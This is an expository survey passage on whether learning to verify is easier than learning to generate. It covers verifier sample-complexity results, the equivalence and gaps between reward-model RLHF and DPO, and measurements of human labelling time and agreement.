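| Accept exactly the listed solutions, and reject any other at the first step that departs from them | Every listed solution to each training problem | About 340 problems are enough |
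| Accept at least half of the correct solutions and no faulty ones | One random correct solution per problem | More than 262,000 in the worst case |

The verifier in the top row is the closest to an ordinary reward model. It takes few examples to learn, but its guarantee covers only solutions from the same source as the training data. If a solver keeps rewriting the steps the verifier rejects until it accepts the solution, the result no longer comes from that source, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

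The strict step-by-step verifier's guarantee holds for any proposed solution to a typical problem. But when each problem has a single listed solution and there are few possible steps, the verifier can also be used to generate that solution, by trying each possible first step until the verifier accepts one, then doing the same for each later step. With ten steps and 50 options for each, this takes at most 500 checks. Conversely, a generator that writes the listed solution can check a proposed one by comparing the two. So in this case the verifier is as hard to learn as the generator.

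A verifier that judges only whole answers gives no such guidance, so finding the same ten-step solution by trial and error could take $50^{10}$ checks, or about $10^{17}$. Balcan and colleagues demonstrate this difficulty with logic formulas that have exactly one satisfying assignment. A simple program can check any proposed assignment, but no efficient program can find the assignment for every such formula unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems quickly. This result supports claim (a) but not claim (c).

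The bottom row of the table shows a case where learning to check takes more examples than learning to produce. The proof uses one problem whose possible solutions fall into $2^{20}$ groups, with every solution correct except those in one unknown group. A learner can produce a correct solution after one demonstration by copying it. Learning to check takes far more demonstrations because each one rules out only its own group as the faulty one. After 262,144 demonstrations, at least three quarters of the groups could still be faulty. A verifier that accepts half of the correct solutions must therefore accept many from groups that haven't been ruled out, and it has at least a one-in-three chance of accepting a faulty solution.

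A single labelled example of a faulty solution would identify the bad group. The result therefore shows how many examples it can take to learn to check from correct solutions alone, and it depends on a class of verifiers that is hard to learn that way. Suppose instead that there are 20 axioms and each verifier allows some subset of them. There are again $2^{20}$ candidate verifiers, but a learner that allows only the axioms it has seen in correct solutions needs a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of axioms.

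### Accepting wrong steps and rejecting right ones

The worst case requires so many examples largely because the verifier must never accept an error. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) examine this requirement in *Verify to Amplify* by counting mistakes. Their verifier judges solutions one at a time, in an order chosen by an adversary, and is told the correct verdict after each. If it follows the majority vote of the candidate verifiers that match every verdict so far, each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so a verifier that starts with $2^{20}$ candidates makes at most 20 mistakes.

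A verifier that must never accept a wrong step has to reject whenever any remaining candidate would reject. In the worst case, it wrongly rejects 1,048,575 solutions before it has eliminated every candidate but the right one. If one wrong acceptance is allowed, the paper's formula caps the total at 1,447 mistakes for any class of this size. In the class that produced the worst case, where exactly one solution is faulty, the total drops to one, because the verifier can accept everything until it meets the faulty solution and reject only that solution afterwards.

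When a verifier guides a generator, wrongly accepting a step has different consequences from wrongly rejecting one. Suppose a generator has a 30% chance of getting each step right, given that the earlier ones are right. On its own, it completes a ten-step solution correctly about six times in a million. With a perfect step-by-step verifier, it can redraw each step until the verifier accepts, which takes about 33 draws on average for the whole solution. If the verifier wrongly accepts a step, the error stays in the solution, whereas after a wrong rejection the generator can usually try again, and at worst the system answers "I don't know".

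Balcan and colleagues prove that a learned verifier can achieve this kind of amplification. The rate of wrong answers depends on how often the verifier accepts something incorrect. All the labels are used to train the verifier, and the generator needs no further training. This is probably the best theoretical case for spending a labelling budget on checking. The result requires that some candidate verifier is perfect and that the generator has a decent chance of producing a correct next step from every correct partial solution it reaches.

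It also requires an expert to label solutions that the generator wrote while working with the verifier being trained. Recordings of the generator working with an expert verifier are not always a good substitute. The expert never rejects a correct step, so the recordings never include what the generator does after a wrongful rejection, which is when it proposes the hidden bad step in the paper's example. In that example, training on recordings can raise the rate of wrong acceptances by a factor proportional to the class's VC dimension, which measures how rich the class is by the largest number of examples that its candidates can label in every possible combination.

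### Enough examples but too much searching

The bounds so far mostly leave out how long the learner takes to find a rule that fits. Xiao (2010), in *Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate*, studies learners that must also be fast. Learning to appreciate means using labelled examples to predict someone's verdicts, such as which pieces of music Alice likes. Learning to create means using unlabelled examples, such as pieces by Beethoven, to generate new ones with nearly the same distribution.

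Xiao proves that if an efficient algorithm could learn to create anything that small circuits generate, then one could also learn to appreciate, meaning to predict any verdict that small circuits compute. The proof treats a piece of music and a listener's verdict on it as a single thing to create, so the learner first builds a generator of these labelled pairs. An algorithm that could learn to create so broadly could also find inputs that make a small circuit produce a given output, and the learner uses this to turn its generator into a predictor of verdicts. The theorem assumes that an efficient process produces the pieces being judged, and Xiao gives evidence that standard proof techniques can't remove this assumption.

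This supports the slogan for learning in general, but not for every task. Xiao shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, creating is easy to learn and appreciating is hard to learn for some classes. For a related pair of tasks, Kearns and colleagues found in 1994 that learning to generate from a distribution can be easy even when learning to compute the probability of an output is infeasible. Naor's *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation* gives distributions for which the opposite holds. Xiao's definition of creating is also stricter than most users need, because it requires matching Beethoven's whole range, not just writing one good piece.

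Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis (2026), in *PAC Learning to Sample*, separate the number of examples from the computing time. Their learner sees random correct outputs, such as valid Python programs, and must generate new ones almost uniformly from the set of all correct outputs. With unlimited computing time, the number of examples it needs grows, up to logarithmic factors, with the VC dimension of the class of candidate rules divided by $\varepsilon$. The number of labelled examples needed to learn to classify outputs as correct or incorrect depends on the same dimension. In this setting, a simple rule therefore takes few examples to learn whether the aim is to check or to produce, and the gap between the two is in computing time.

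That gap doesn't always favour checking either. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert), there is a class for which learning to generate is efficient but learning to predict labels one at a time, against an adversary, is not. Kalavasis and colleagues also give a class where finding a rule that fits labelled examples is easy, and so is generating from a known rule, yet no efficient algorithm can learn from examples how to generate. This second result assumes a secure form of digital signature, in which anyone with the public key can check a signature, but a forger who has a collection of signed messages still can't sign new ones.

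A fitted rule may be a poor guide to generation because correct outputs can be extremely rare. Suppose one possible output in a million is correct. A verifier that rejects everything is right on 99.9999% of random outputs, but it can't be used to produce a correct one. A verifier that accepts every correct output and one in a thousand of the others is 99.9% accurate, but a generator that draws outputs at random and keeps those the verifier accepts will produce about a thousand wrong outputs for each correct one. Kalavasis and colleagues point out that errors have to be small relative to the number of correct outputs.

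## What theory predicts when both routes use the same comparisons

Claim (d), that two-stage training yields a better generator than direct training from the same labels, could be false even if the verifier is easy to learn. A short argument from information theory suggests that a generator trained against the verifier can't beat one trained with DPO on the same comparisons.

A reward model is a function of the comparisons that developers fit it to. By the data-processing inequality, processing data can't add information about where the data came from. If $P$ stands for the annotators' preferences, $D$ for their comparisons and $\hat r$ for the fitted reward model, then

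$$I(P;\hat r) \le I(P;D)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The 300 comparisons that took an annotator ten hours carry at most 300 bits about her preferences. If the reward model then scores a million new summaries, the million scores still carry at most 300 bits about them.

Reinforcement learning does not change this. The generator writes new outputs during training (on-policy samples), but the reward model scores them, so they add no human judgement. Swamy and colleagues, who set out this puzzle, point out that a developer with unlimited computing power could calculate the best generator for a given reward model without drawing any samples.

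The inequality leaves some room for reward models to have an advantage. DPO's generator is also a function of the comparisons, so it may lose information too. The inequality doesn't measure how much of the available information a training procedure uses, either. Swamy and colleagues note that filling in another square of a Sudoku makes the puzzle easier, even though it adds no information because the clues already determine the solution.

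### When both routes give the same generator

Swamy and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, two-stage training and DPO produce the same generator. Every generator has an implicit reward, so the set of generators that a language model can represent (the generator class) defines a set of reward functions. The result holds if this set matches the set of reward functions that a reward model can represent (the reward class) and optimisation is exact.

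For example, suppose a post has only three possible summaries, A, B and C, and the reference model gives each a probability of one third. Annotators prefer A to B in three comparisons out of four, and B to C in three out of four. The reward model fits these choices by scoring A above B by $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$, and B above C by the same amount. With $\beta = 1$, the best generator for those scores has probabilities in the ratio 9 : 3 : 1, or 69%, 23% and 8%. DPO fits the probabilities directly to the same choices, making A three times as likely as B and B three times as likely as C, which gives the same percentages.

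In the general proof, the reward model and DPO minimise the same loss over the same set of reward functions, so they arrive at the same function. Reinforcement learning then looks for the generator whose probabilities are closest to the ideal ones for that function. The function is the implicit reward of DPO's generator, so DPO's generator already has the ideal probabilities. Since the generator class contains DPO's generator, reinforcement learning returns that generator.

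The proof relies on these assumptions:

- The two classes express the same reward functions, apart from constants that cancel when comparing outputs to the same prompt.
- Both routes fit the same comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, and use the same reference model and $\beta$.
- Every optimisation finds the best solution, and there is only one. (If there are several, the result applies to the set of best solutions.)
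- When training uses a reference model, the generator class contains the solution that DPO would find if it could choose among all possible generators.

The theorems do not require many comparisons, good coverage of the possible outputs, or annotators whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. With poor labels, both routes would produce the same poor generator. If the routes produce different generators in practice, at least one of the theorems' assumptions must be false.

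Exact optimisation is the least realistic of these assumptions, since training favours some functions a network can represent over others. Swamy and colleagues rely on such a bias when they explain the advantage of two-stage training by saying that simple verifiers take fewer comparisons to learn than the generators that are best for them.

### When a model can't represent the truth

The assumption about matching classes can also fail. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) study cases where the reward class lacks the true reward, the generator class lacks the best generator, or both. They assume exact optimisation and unlimited comparisons, so any gap comes from what the models can represent. They rate each generator by its expected true reward minus the KL penalty.

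| | Generator class contains the best generator | Generator class lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward class contains the true reward** | Tie | Two-stage training wins or ties |
| **Reward class lacks it** | DPO wins or ties | Either can win |

One of their examples shows how two-stage training can do better when the generator is weak. Summaries A and B each have a true reward of 12, and C has a true reward of 0. The generator has a single adjustable number $x$, between −4 and 4, and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to $e^{x/2}$, $e^{-x/2}$ and 1. Whenever it makes A more likely than C, it makes B less likely than C.

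In the comparisons, A and B both beat C almost every time, and A and B beat each other equally often. Raising $x$ above zero fits the comparisons of A with C better but fits all the others worse, and lowering it below zero does the same with A and B swapped. DPO therefore arrives at $x = 0$ and writes each summary a third of the time, however many comparisons it is trained on. Two-stage training learns the true rewards exactly, and reinforcement learning then finds the $x$ that scores highest. At $x = 4$, the generator writes A about 87% of the time and C about 12%. After the KL penalty (with $\beta = 1$), it scores 9.9, against 8 for DPO's generator.

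DPO does worse here because it is trained to match every comparison, including the tie between A and B. The tie doesn't matter for a generator that can do well by writing A nearly every time. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO, which collects new comparisons of the generator's own outputs during training, also stays at $x = 0$ in this example. Their online DPO takes its labels from the true preferences, so in practice it would need a larger labelling budget.

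The outcome reverses if the reward model has the limitation instead. Suppose it must score C halfway between A and B, while the generator can represent any probabilities. The best fit gives all three summaries the same score, so reinforcement learning leaves the generator the same as the reference model, and it still writes C a third of the time. DPO fits the comparisons without using that reward model. With the same rewards and $\beta$ as before, its generator writes C about three times in a million and scores 11.6, against 8 for two-stage training.

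When both models are too weak, the routes tie if their classes match. If one class contains the other, either route can do better, and a better reward model doesn't guarantee a better generator. In one example, the reward model can represent only a single function, which wrongly ranks the good summary B below the bad summary C. Training against it still moves the generator towards summary A and scores 0.73, compared with 0.67 for DPO, where a good summary earns 1. In another example, a larger reward class lets the reward model fit the comparisons better, but its scores double the true differences, and two-stage training does worse than DPO.

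Only experiments can show which case applies to real language models. Shi and colleagues argue that, at equal size, the generator is more likely than the reward model to be the weak one. A reward model only has to score complete outputs, but DPO's generator needs suitable probabilities for the next token after every partial output. But developers have sometimes used reward models much smaller than their generators. Shi and colleagues mention OpenAI's 2022 work on following instructions, which paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter generator. If the smaller model couldn't represent the annotators' preferences, that choice would have favoured DPO.

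Their small experiments with GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, fit the predictions. Two-stage training beat online DPO when they froze the first half of the generator's layers, and online DPO did better when they froze most of the reward model. But the first experiment used the model that defined the true reward instead of a reward model fitted to comparisons, so it doesn't compare the routes with equal labels.

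### Why the generator may need more comparisons

Shi and colleagues' other main result concerns limited data, with both classes able to represent the truth. Because a language model writes one token at a time, the best probability for an early token depends on the rewards of all the outputs that could follow. Leaving out the prompt, the best generator has the form

$$\pi^\star(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \, e^{q^\star(y_{\le t})/\beta}$$

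For a complete output, $q^\star$ is the true reward. For a partial one, it combines the values of every possible next token $s$:

$$q^\star(y_{\le t}) = \beta \log \sum_s \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s \mid y_{\le t}) \, e^{q^\star(y_{\le t},\,s)/\beta}$$

Suppose outputs have two words, and the true reward is 2 if the second word is "works" and 0 otherwise. The reference model follows "It" with "works" 90% of the time, but follows "Nothing" with "works" only 10% of the time. A reward model can ignore the first word, but the best generator has to change how often it picks each one. With $\beta = 1$, the value of $q^\star$ is $\ln(0.9e^2 + 0.1) \approx 1.91$ after "It" and 0.49 after "Nothing", so the generator has to multiply the reference model's odds of "It" over "Nothing" by about 4.1. It needs a similar adjustment for every other first word, and all of these adjustments depend on the reference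 model as well as the reward. So a reward that depends on very few properties of the output can give DPO a target that depends on many.

Shi and colleagues prove this for a specially constructed task with two-token outputs. They describe tokens by $d$ numerical features. The part of the reward that the models must learn depends on only $k$ of them, while the corresponding part of DPO's target can depend on all $d$. The error is the average squared mistake in the predicted reward differences over $n$ training pairs. The table works out the bounds for $d = 10{,}000$ and $k = 10$, ignoring constants:

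| Method | Order of the error | 20,000 comparisons | 100 million comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $d/n$ | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| Reward model with at most $k$ non-zero weights | $k \ln d/n$ | 0.005 | 0.0000009 |
| Reward model with a penalty on the size of its weights | $\sqrt{k \ln d/n}$ | 0.07 | 0.001 |

With 20,000 comparisons, limiting the reward model to $k$ non-zero weights reduces the bound by a factor of about 100. But 0.5 is only an upper bound on DPO's error, and DPO might do much better. Shi and colleagues prove that no estimator for the DPO model can have error below order $d/n$, but their result only applies once $n$ reaches about $d^2$, which here is 100 million comparisons.

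The limit on non-zero weights is also hard to apply. The obvious method is to try all of the nearly $3 \times 10^{33}$ sets of ten features. Penalising the size of the weights is more practical, but its guarantee improves more slowly as comparisons are added. At 100 million comparisons, where the lower bound for DPO applies, the penalised reward model's upper bound is ten times that lower bound. In this example, the theorem therefore proves an advantage only for the method that may need an exhaustive search. The same is true of the bounds on the final generator's quality. At 100 million comparisons, two-stage training falls short of the best generator by at most about 0.1 with the limit and 3 with the penalty, while DPO falls short by at least about 1.

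The task also favours the reward model, because Shi and colleagues chose features for the second token that already include the complicated part of DPO's target. The reward model can use that part directly, but it cancels out of the generator's probabilities for the second token, so the generator has to learn it through the first token. If the whole output were a single choice with the same features for both models, the two routes would need the same number of comparisons.

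### Bounds that favour DPO or neither route

An earlier analysis reached a less one-sided result. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compared a linear reward model with $d_R$ parameters and a generator with $d_P$ parameters whose log-probabilities are linear apart from normalisation. They measured how far each route falls short of the highest possible true reward. Apart from a term that both routes share, their bounds are of order

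$$\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}} \quad \text{for two-stage training,} \qquad \frac{d_P}{\beta n} \quad \text{for DPO}$$

If both models have 100 parameters and $\beta$ is 0.1, both bounds are 0.1 at 10,000 comparisons. At a million comparisons, they are 0.01 for two-stage training and 0.001 for DPO. So with a fixed $\beta$ and enough comparisons, DPO has the better bound even when its generator has several times as many parameters as the reward model. If developers instead reduce $\beta$ in proportion to $\sqrt{d_P/n}$ as comparisons accumulate, DPO's bound becomes $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, and the route with fewer parameters has the better bound. This supports the usual intuition about simple verifiers, but only where the reward model has fewer parameters than the generator. Shi and colleagues' separation doesn't need that condition, because both of their models have $d$ parameters for each token.

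Nika and colleagues also consider the case where the reward model can't represent the true reward. Two-stage training then has a constant error that more comparisons don't reduce. DPO also has an extra error, equal to $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the best generator in its class and the best generator overall. They argue that developers can control this error by lowering $\beta$. But the error is exactly how far the best generator in the class falls short of the optimum on the KL-penalised objective, so lowering $\beta$ can remove it only if the class contains a nearly optimal generator, as it does in Shi and colleagues' example where DPO wins.

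General worst-case bounds don't separate the routes at all. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, assume that the truth lies in the relevant class and derive the same kind of upper bound for both:

$$H^{3/2} \, V e^{2V} \sqrt{\frac{C \log |\Pi|}{n}}$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps in an output, $V$ is the range of the rewards, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate generators. $C$ measures how much more often a trained generator may take a given step than the model that supplied the training outputs. The two bounds hold for slightly different objectives, and both are very loose. When $V = 5$, the factor $e^{2V}$ alone is about 22,000. Although the bounds have the same form, they are too loose to rule out either route doing much better on a particular task.

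### Whether real reward models benefit from simplicity

Developers normally fit reward models by minimising the plain Bradley-Terry loss, with no limit on how many features the model uses. For a linear reward model trained this way, the standard guarantee is an error of order $d/n$, the same as for DPO. So the argument from sparse rewards applies to ordinary reward models only if training itself favours functions that depend on few features. Neural networks may well have such a bias, but the theorem doesn't show that they do.

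Real rewards may also be less sparse than ten features in 10,000. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that an effective reward model, fine-tuned on top of frozen features, can use 4.2% to 7.5% of them, or 420 to 750 features for $d = 10{,}000$. At 20,000 comparisons, the reward model's error bound is then 0.19 to 0.35, against 0.5 for DPO. Its advantage falls from a factor of about 100 to a factor between 1.4 and 2.6, which the ignored constants could cancel.

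Shi and colleagues did find an advantage for the explicit reward model in ordinary training. They trained GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons from a safety dataset, once as a reward model and once with DPO. When comparisons were scarce, the explicit reward model learned the preferences better than DPO's implicit one. This fits the idea that training favours simple rewards. However, it is evidence about claim (c) more than claim (d), because the experiment compared the quality of the two reward models, not of the generators they would produce.

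The same result could also occur because implicit reward models rely more heavily on particular tokens. Razin and colleagues trace this difference to how the two kinds of reward model change during training. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's hidden representation, a list of numbers that summarizes the whole output, so two paraphrases with similar representations tend to get similar scores. In an implicit reward model, training that raises the reward of one output can leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged or even lower it. If this explanation is right, the explicit reward model has an advantage even if checking is no simpler than producing.

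### What an experiment would have to find

These theories predict different things when developers vary the number of comparisons, the size of the models or the kind of output. If the equivalence theorems are a good guide to practice, two networks that can represent the same reward functions should produce increasingly similar generators as developers train them closer to the optimum, whether they use few comparisons or many. A gap that remains after careful optimisation would be evidence that the theorems don't describe real training well, though not that their proofs are wrong.

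If the gap comes from a model that is too weak, more comparisons won't close it. Shrinking the generator should favour two-stage training, and shrinking the reward model should favour DPO. Researchers who vary only one of the sizes could easily conclude that one method is better in general.

If two-stage training wins because rewards are simpler than generators, its lead should disappear once there are enough comparisons to determine the generator directly. That could take far more comparisons than any existing dataset contains, so a steady lead across the available range wouldn't refute this theory. Swamy and colleagues also predict that the lead should disappear for very short outputs and for rewards as complicated as the best generator, such as ROUGE-L with hidden reference summaries. Nika and colleagues' bounds suggest that DPO could even overtake two-stage training if $\beta$ stays fixed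 and both models can represent the truth.

If Razin and colleagues' explanation is right, the explicit reward model should have its clearest advantage on outputs that paraphrase or translate the training examples. It need not have an advantage on a new subject, such as mathematics after training on general chat. To separate the effect of wording from the effect of simple rewards, an experiment would have to change the wording without changing how hard the outputs are to judge or to produce.

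## How people compare at judging and at producing

Claim (b), that people judge outputs faster or more reliably than they produce them, is the one that can be tested by timing people. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) gives the best timings, because the same trained labellers both wrote summaries of passages from novels and chose between pairs of machine-written summaries. Reading the passage took about 2.5 minutes either way. Writing then took 4 minutes and choosing took 1.5, so a demonstration took 6.5 minutes in total and a comparison took 4.

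The gap widens when labellers make several judgements after reading a passage once. They usually compared three summaries of the same passage with each other, which brought the average down to 1.8 minutes per comparison. The researchers also briefly had one person write several summaries of the same passage as demonstrations, but stopped because the summaries were too similar.

### Minutes and dollars

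Two other studies report figures for both judging and producing. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) paid crowd workers to judge answers to ambiguous factual questions. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals from 44 occupations to judge work such as spreadsheets, slide decks and design files.

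| Task | Producing one output | Judging | Comparisons in the time of one output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of a passage from a novel | 6.5 minutes | 4 minutes, or 1.8 each in sets of three | 1.6, or 3.6 in sets |
| Short answer to an ambiguous question | About 15 minutes | About 6 minutes for six pairs | About 15 |
| Professional task | 7 hours on average | Over an hour per comparison | Fewer than 7 |
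| Summary of a whole novel | Over 13 hours | Over 12 hours, if the judge reads the book | About 1 |

The figures for short answers make judging look easier than it is. The 15-minute figure comes from the team that built the original question set, and that team used different annotators. The judges also had one of those human-written answers as a reference, so the writers had already done part of the judges' work. For the professional tasks, experts estimated the seven hours rather than measuring it.

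Wu, Hu and colleagues also collected more detailed feedback by having workers mark each error in a single answer and then correct it. This also took about six minutes. Correcting a machine's answer was therefore much quicker than writing one, but the instructions asked for minimal edits, so a mediocre answer's other weaknesses would remain.

At $1.65 a question, each of the six comparisons cost about 28 cents. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter procedure. Annotators had to use a search engine when a task involved checking facts, and had to have a language model run the code when a task depended on whether code was correct, but they made the final judgement themselves. Such checks take extra time, so a price from one dataset may not apply to another.

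### When reading takes most of the time

The time saved by judging nearly disappears for whole novels because the judge and the writer both have to understand the book. If understanding it takes 12 of the 13 hours, judging can save little more than the last hour.

Long answers pose a milder version of the same problem. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators needed 419 seconds to choose between two long answers to a difficult query. When they also marked specific passages, the time rose only to 455 seconds, since they had already read the answers carefully. The extra 36 seconds raised the yield from one training pair to about ten, though all but one were synthetic, built from the passages that annotators disliked.

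Giving reasons takes longer when people do it afterwards. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) found that evaluators took just under a minute to judge a chatbot's response, and another 4.6 to 5.1 minutes when they went back and explained their thinking aloud.

How much a judge has to read also depends on the kind of error. In *One note in three* (2026), a clinician checked 16 reported errors in medical notes written by AI. Each check took under 90 seconds when the note and a quoted piece of evidence were enough to decide. The slowest took 13.9 minutes, because the reported error was a missing working diagnosis and checking it meant reading the whole transcript of the consultation. One reader and 16 items are thin evidence, but the pattern matches the theory. A quotation can serve as a certificate for an error, but not for an omission, which is a claim about the entire text.

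Judging therefore takes much less effort than producing when most of the effort goes into composing the output, as with a slide deck or a short answer based on supplied passages. It takes only slightly less when most of the effort goes into understanding the source, as with a single summary of a long document.

### How often judges agree

A quick judgement is useful only if it is right. Few of these tasks have an answer key, so researchers usually measure how often two judges agree. Two judges guessing at random on a two-way choice would agree 50% of the time. Writing has no direct equivalent of this measure, because two good summaries of the same post can differ. This makes the "more reliably" half of claim (b) hard to test.

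Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers comparing summaries of Reddit posts agreed with each other 72% of the time. On one subset, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, so expertise made little difference. Discussion helped far more, with researchers agreeing on about 95% of comparisons after talking them over.

Agreement with the researchers also depended on which summaries were paired. It was about 85% for the best labellers on the easiest pairs, which compared a human-written summary with one from an early model. It fell to about 65% for the weakest labellers on the hardest pairs, where both summaries came from the same model after reinforcement learning. Developers need more of these hard pairs as training goes on, because both outputs then come from the model they are trying to improve.

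Agreement is similar or lower on other tasks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) used about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test. Those who labelled the training data agreed 72.6% of the time, and a separate group that took no such test agreed 77.3% of the time. In Patwardhan and colleagues' study, professionals judging work from their own occupation agreed 71% of the time, even though each comparison took over an hour. In *HREF* (2024), which covers 11 kinds of instruction, people agreed 67.0% of the time overall, with a range of 59.5% to 74.3% across the kinds.

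The lowest figure comes from *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024), where people chose which of two texts would better achieve a given outcome. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.170, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If both options were chosen equally often, two judges would agree 58.5% of the time. The judges had to predict how a text would affect other people, and reading it more carefully may not help with that.

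Narrower questions get more consistent answers. When Wu, Hu and colleagues asked about specific errors, two workers agreed 83% of the time on whether a sub-sentence was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, 92% of the time on whether a sentence contained a factual error, and 85% of the time on whether an answer was missing information. The last figure is weaker evidence of consistency because workers called 75% of answers incomplete, and two people applying that label at random at that rate would agree 62.5% of the time.

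### How much a noisy comparison conveys

Suppose either of two outputs is equally likely to be the better one, and an annotator picks the better one with probability $p$. Her choice then carries

$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information about which is better. This is 1 bit if she is always right, 0.53 if she is right 90% of the time, and only 0.12 if she is right 70% of the time. One label at 90% accuracy is worth about four and a half labels at 70%. If a quick judgement takes one minute and a careful one takes three, the careful one is the better buy.

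An agreement rate must be converted to get $p$, the probability that an annotator is right. Two annotators who are each right with probability $p$, independently, agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. The labellers' 72% agreement on Reddit summaries would then mean that each was right 83% of the time, for about 0.35 bits per label. The 58.5% agreement on texts meant to achieve an outcome would mean 71% accuracy and 0.13 bits. This conversion assumes that all pairs are equally hard and that annotators' errors are independent. If annotators share a bias, such as a liking for long answers, they will agree often and still be wrong.

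Asking several people the same question is an inefficient way to reduce labelling errors. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority of three labels, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. If we treat the researchers as correct, the information rose from 0.14 to 0.22 bits, which is about one and a half times as much for three times the work. This fits their decision to collect only one label for most comparisons.

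Counting pairs can also overstate how much information annotators supplied. The contractors in the instruction-following study ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt. A ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairs, which could carry 36 bits if they were independent. But nine outputs have only 362,880 possible rankings, so the ranking carries at most 18.5 bits. When the researchers shuffled the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they kept all the pairs from each prompt together.

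Developers can get more from each comparison by choosing the pairs well. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) simulated judges comparing 100 items with hidden quality scores. The best method repeatedly chose pairs whose outcome was hard to predict. It needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, and random pairing needed more than 17,500 to outperform it. The simulated judges made more errors on close pairs, as real ones do, but the simulation did not count any extra time for judging those pairs.

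Wu, Ouyang and colleagues estimate that a demonstration may carry thousands of bits of information, while a comparison carries less than one. But much of the information in a demonstration is about wording and has little to do with what makes a summary good. By their timings, a labeller can make 3.6 comparisons in the time it takes to write one demonstration. At 0.35 bits each, those comparisons carry about 1.3 bits in total, so the demonstration is the better use of the labeller's time if more than roughly 1.3 of its bits help the generator to write better summaries.

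While the generator still gets the length and format wrong, it can easily learn something from a labeller's summary. Once it writes about as well as the labeller, it may learn little from her summary except her choice of words. A comparison can still show which of two good outputs she prefers.

### Help for the judge

Labellers can judge faster if they have less to read. To summarise novels, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues had a model summarise short passages, then summarise those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. A labeller judged each summary only against the text or summaries it was made from. Three comparisons took 10 to 15 minutes at any level of summary, compared with 12 hours to read the book.

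A labeller who saw only one passage of a book could miss errors that the wider context would reveal. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand for a dance. The model saw only that passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. A labeller with the same passage had no good way to tell that this was wrong, and neither did anyone who later judged a summary built on it.

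*PlaylistEval* (2026) uses a similar approach for answers about videos that can last a day or more. A language model retrieved the key moments for each sentence of an answer, and the interface underlined the differences between the two answers. Judges took a median of 7 to 11 minutes, and 93.0% of their ratings favoured the answer the benchmark's designers had intended to be better. As with the novels, the judge depends on a model and may never see a moment that it failed to retrieve.

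Another way is to have a model point out possible flaws, as Leike proposed for code. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) separates three abilities that this relies on:

- **Generating** is measured by the average quality of the model's answers.
- **Discriminating** is measured by the quality of the best of $N$ answers, as chosen by the model's own scores.
- **Critiquing** is measured by the quality of the best of $N$ answers when the choice depends on how serious a flaw the model's critique identifies, with a person checking that the flaw is real.

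If a model discriminates better than it critiques, its scores identify bad answers whose flaws its critiques don't explain. A person who relies on the critiques gets no help with those answers. The measured gap can also be negative, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the model explains flaws better than it detects them. The critiquing measure includes a human check and the discriminating measure doesn't, which gives critiquing an advantage on simple tasks. The paper therefore also uses a version that replaces the person with a model trained to predict how helpful people find a critique.

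People may also accept critiques too readily. The clinician in *One note in three* accepted all 16 of the reported errors, and a physician who co-wrote the paper accepted 29 of 30. The reports may have been right. Including some reports known to be false would show whether the readers could reject them.

### Code review once AI writes the code

Programming provides a large test of what happens when producing becomes easy and judging doesn't. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The company measured output by counting pull requests, proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before merging. By April 2026, the average developer opened 44 a month, up from 21 in early 2025, and the median pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61.

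The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. Automated review covered 84%, up from about 19%. By these figures, people commented on roughly 1.7 times as many pull requests, so they were reviewing more in total but still falling behind.

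After adjusting for size, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than others by the same author in the same month. They didn't need more rounds of revision. Developers also didn't later reverse a larger share of changes, so the thinner review caused no sudden drop in quality. But He and colleagues caution that many defects and maintenance problems don't lead to reversals, and the company applied the AI label itself, perhaps more often to safer changes.

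In these results, writing sped up because models took over much of it, while people still had to read the output at their own pace. This doesn't show that a programmer takes longer to review a change than to write it. Claim (b) compares a person's judging with the same person's producing, so it could remain true even when human review is the slowest step. But the comparison is less useful if a model can write the code, because the time a person would have needed to write it no longer determines how much time to allow for checking it.

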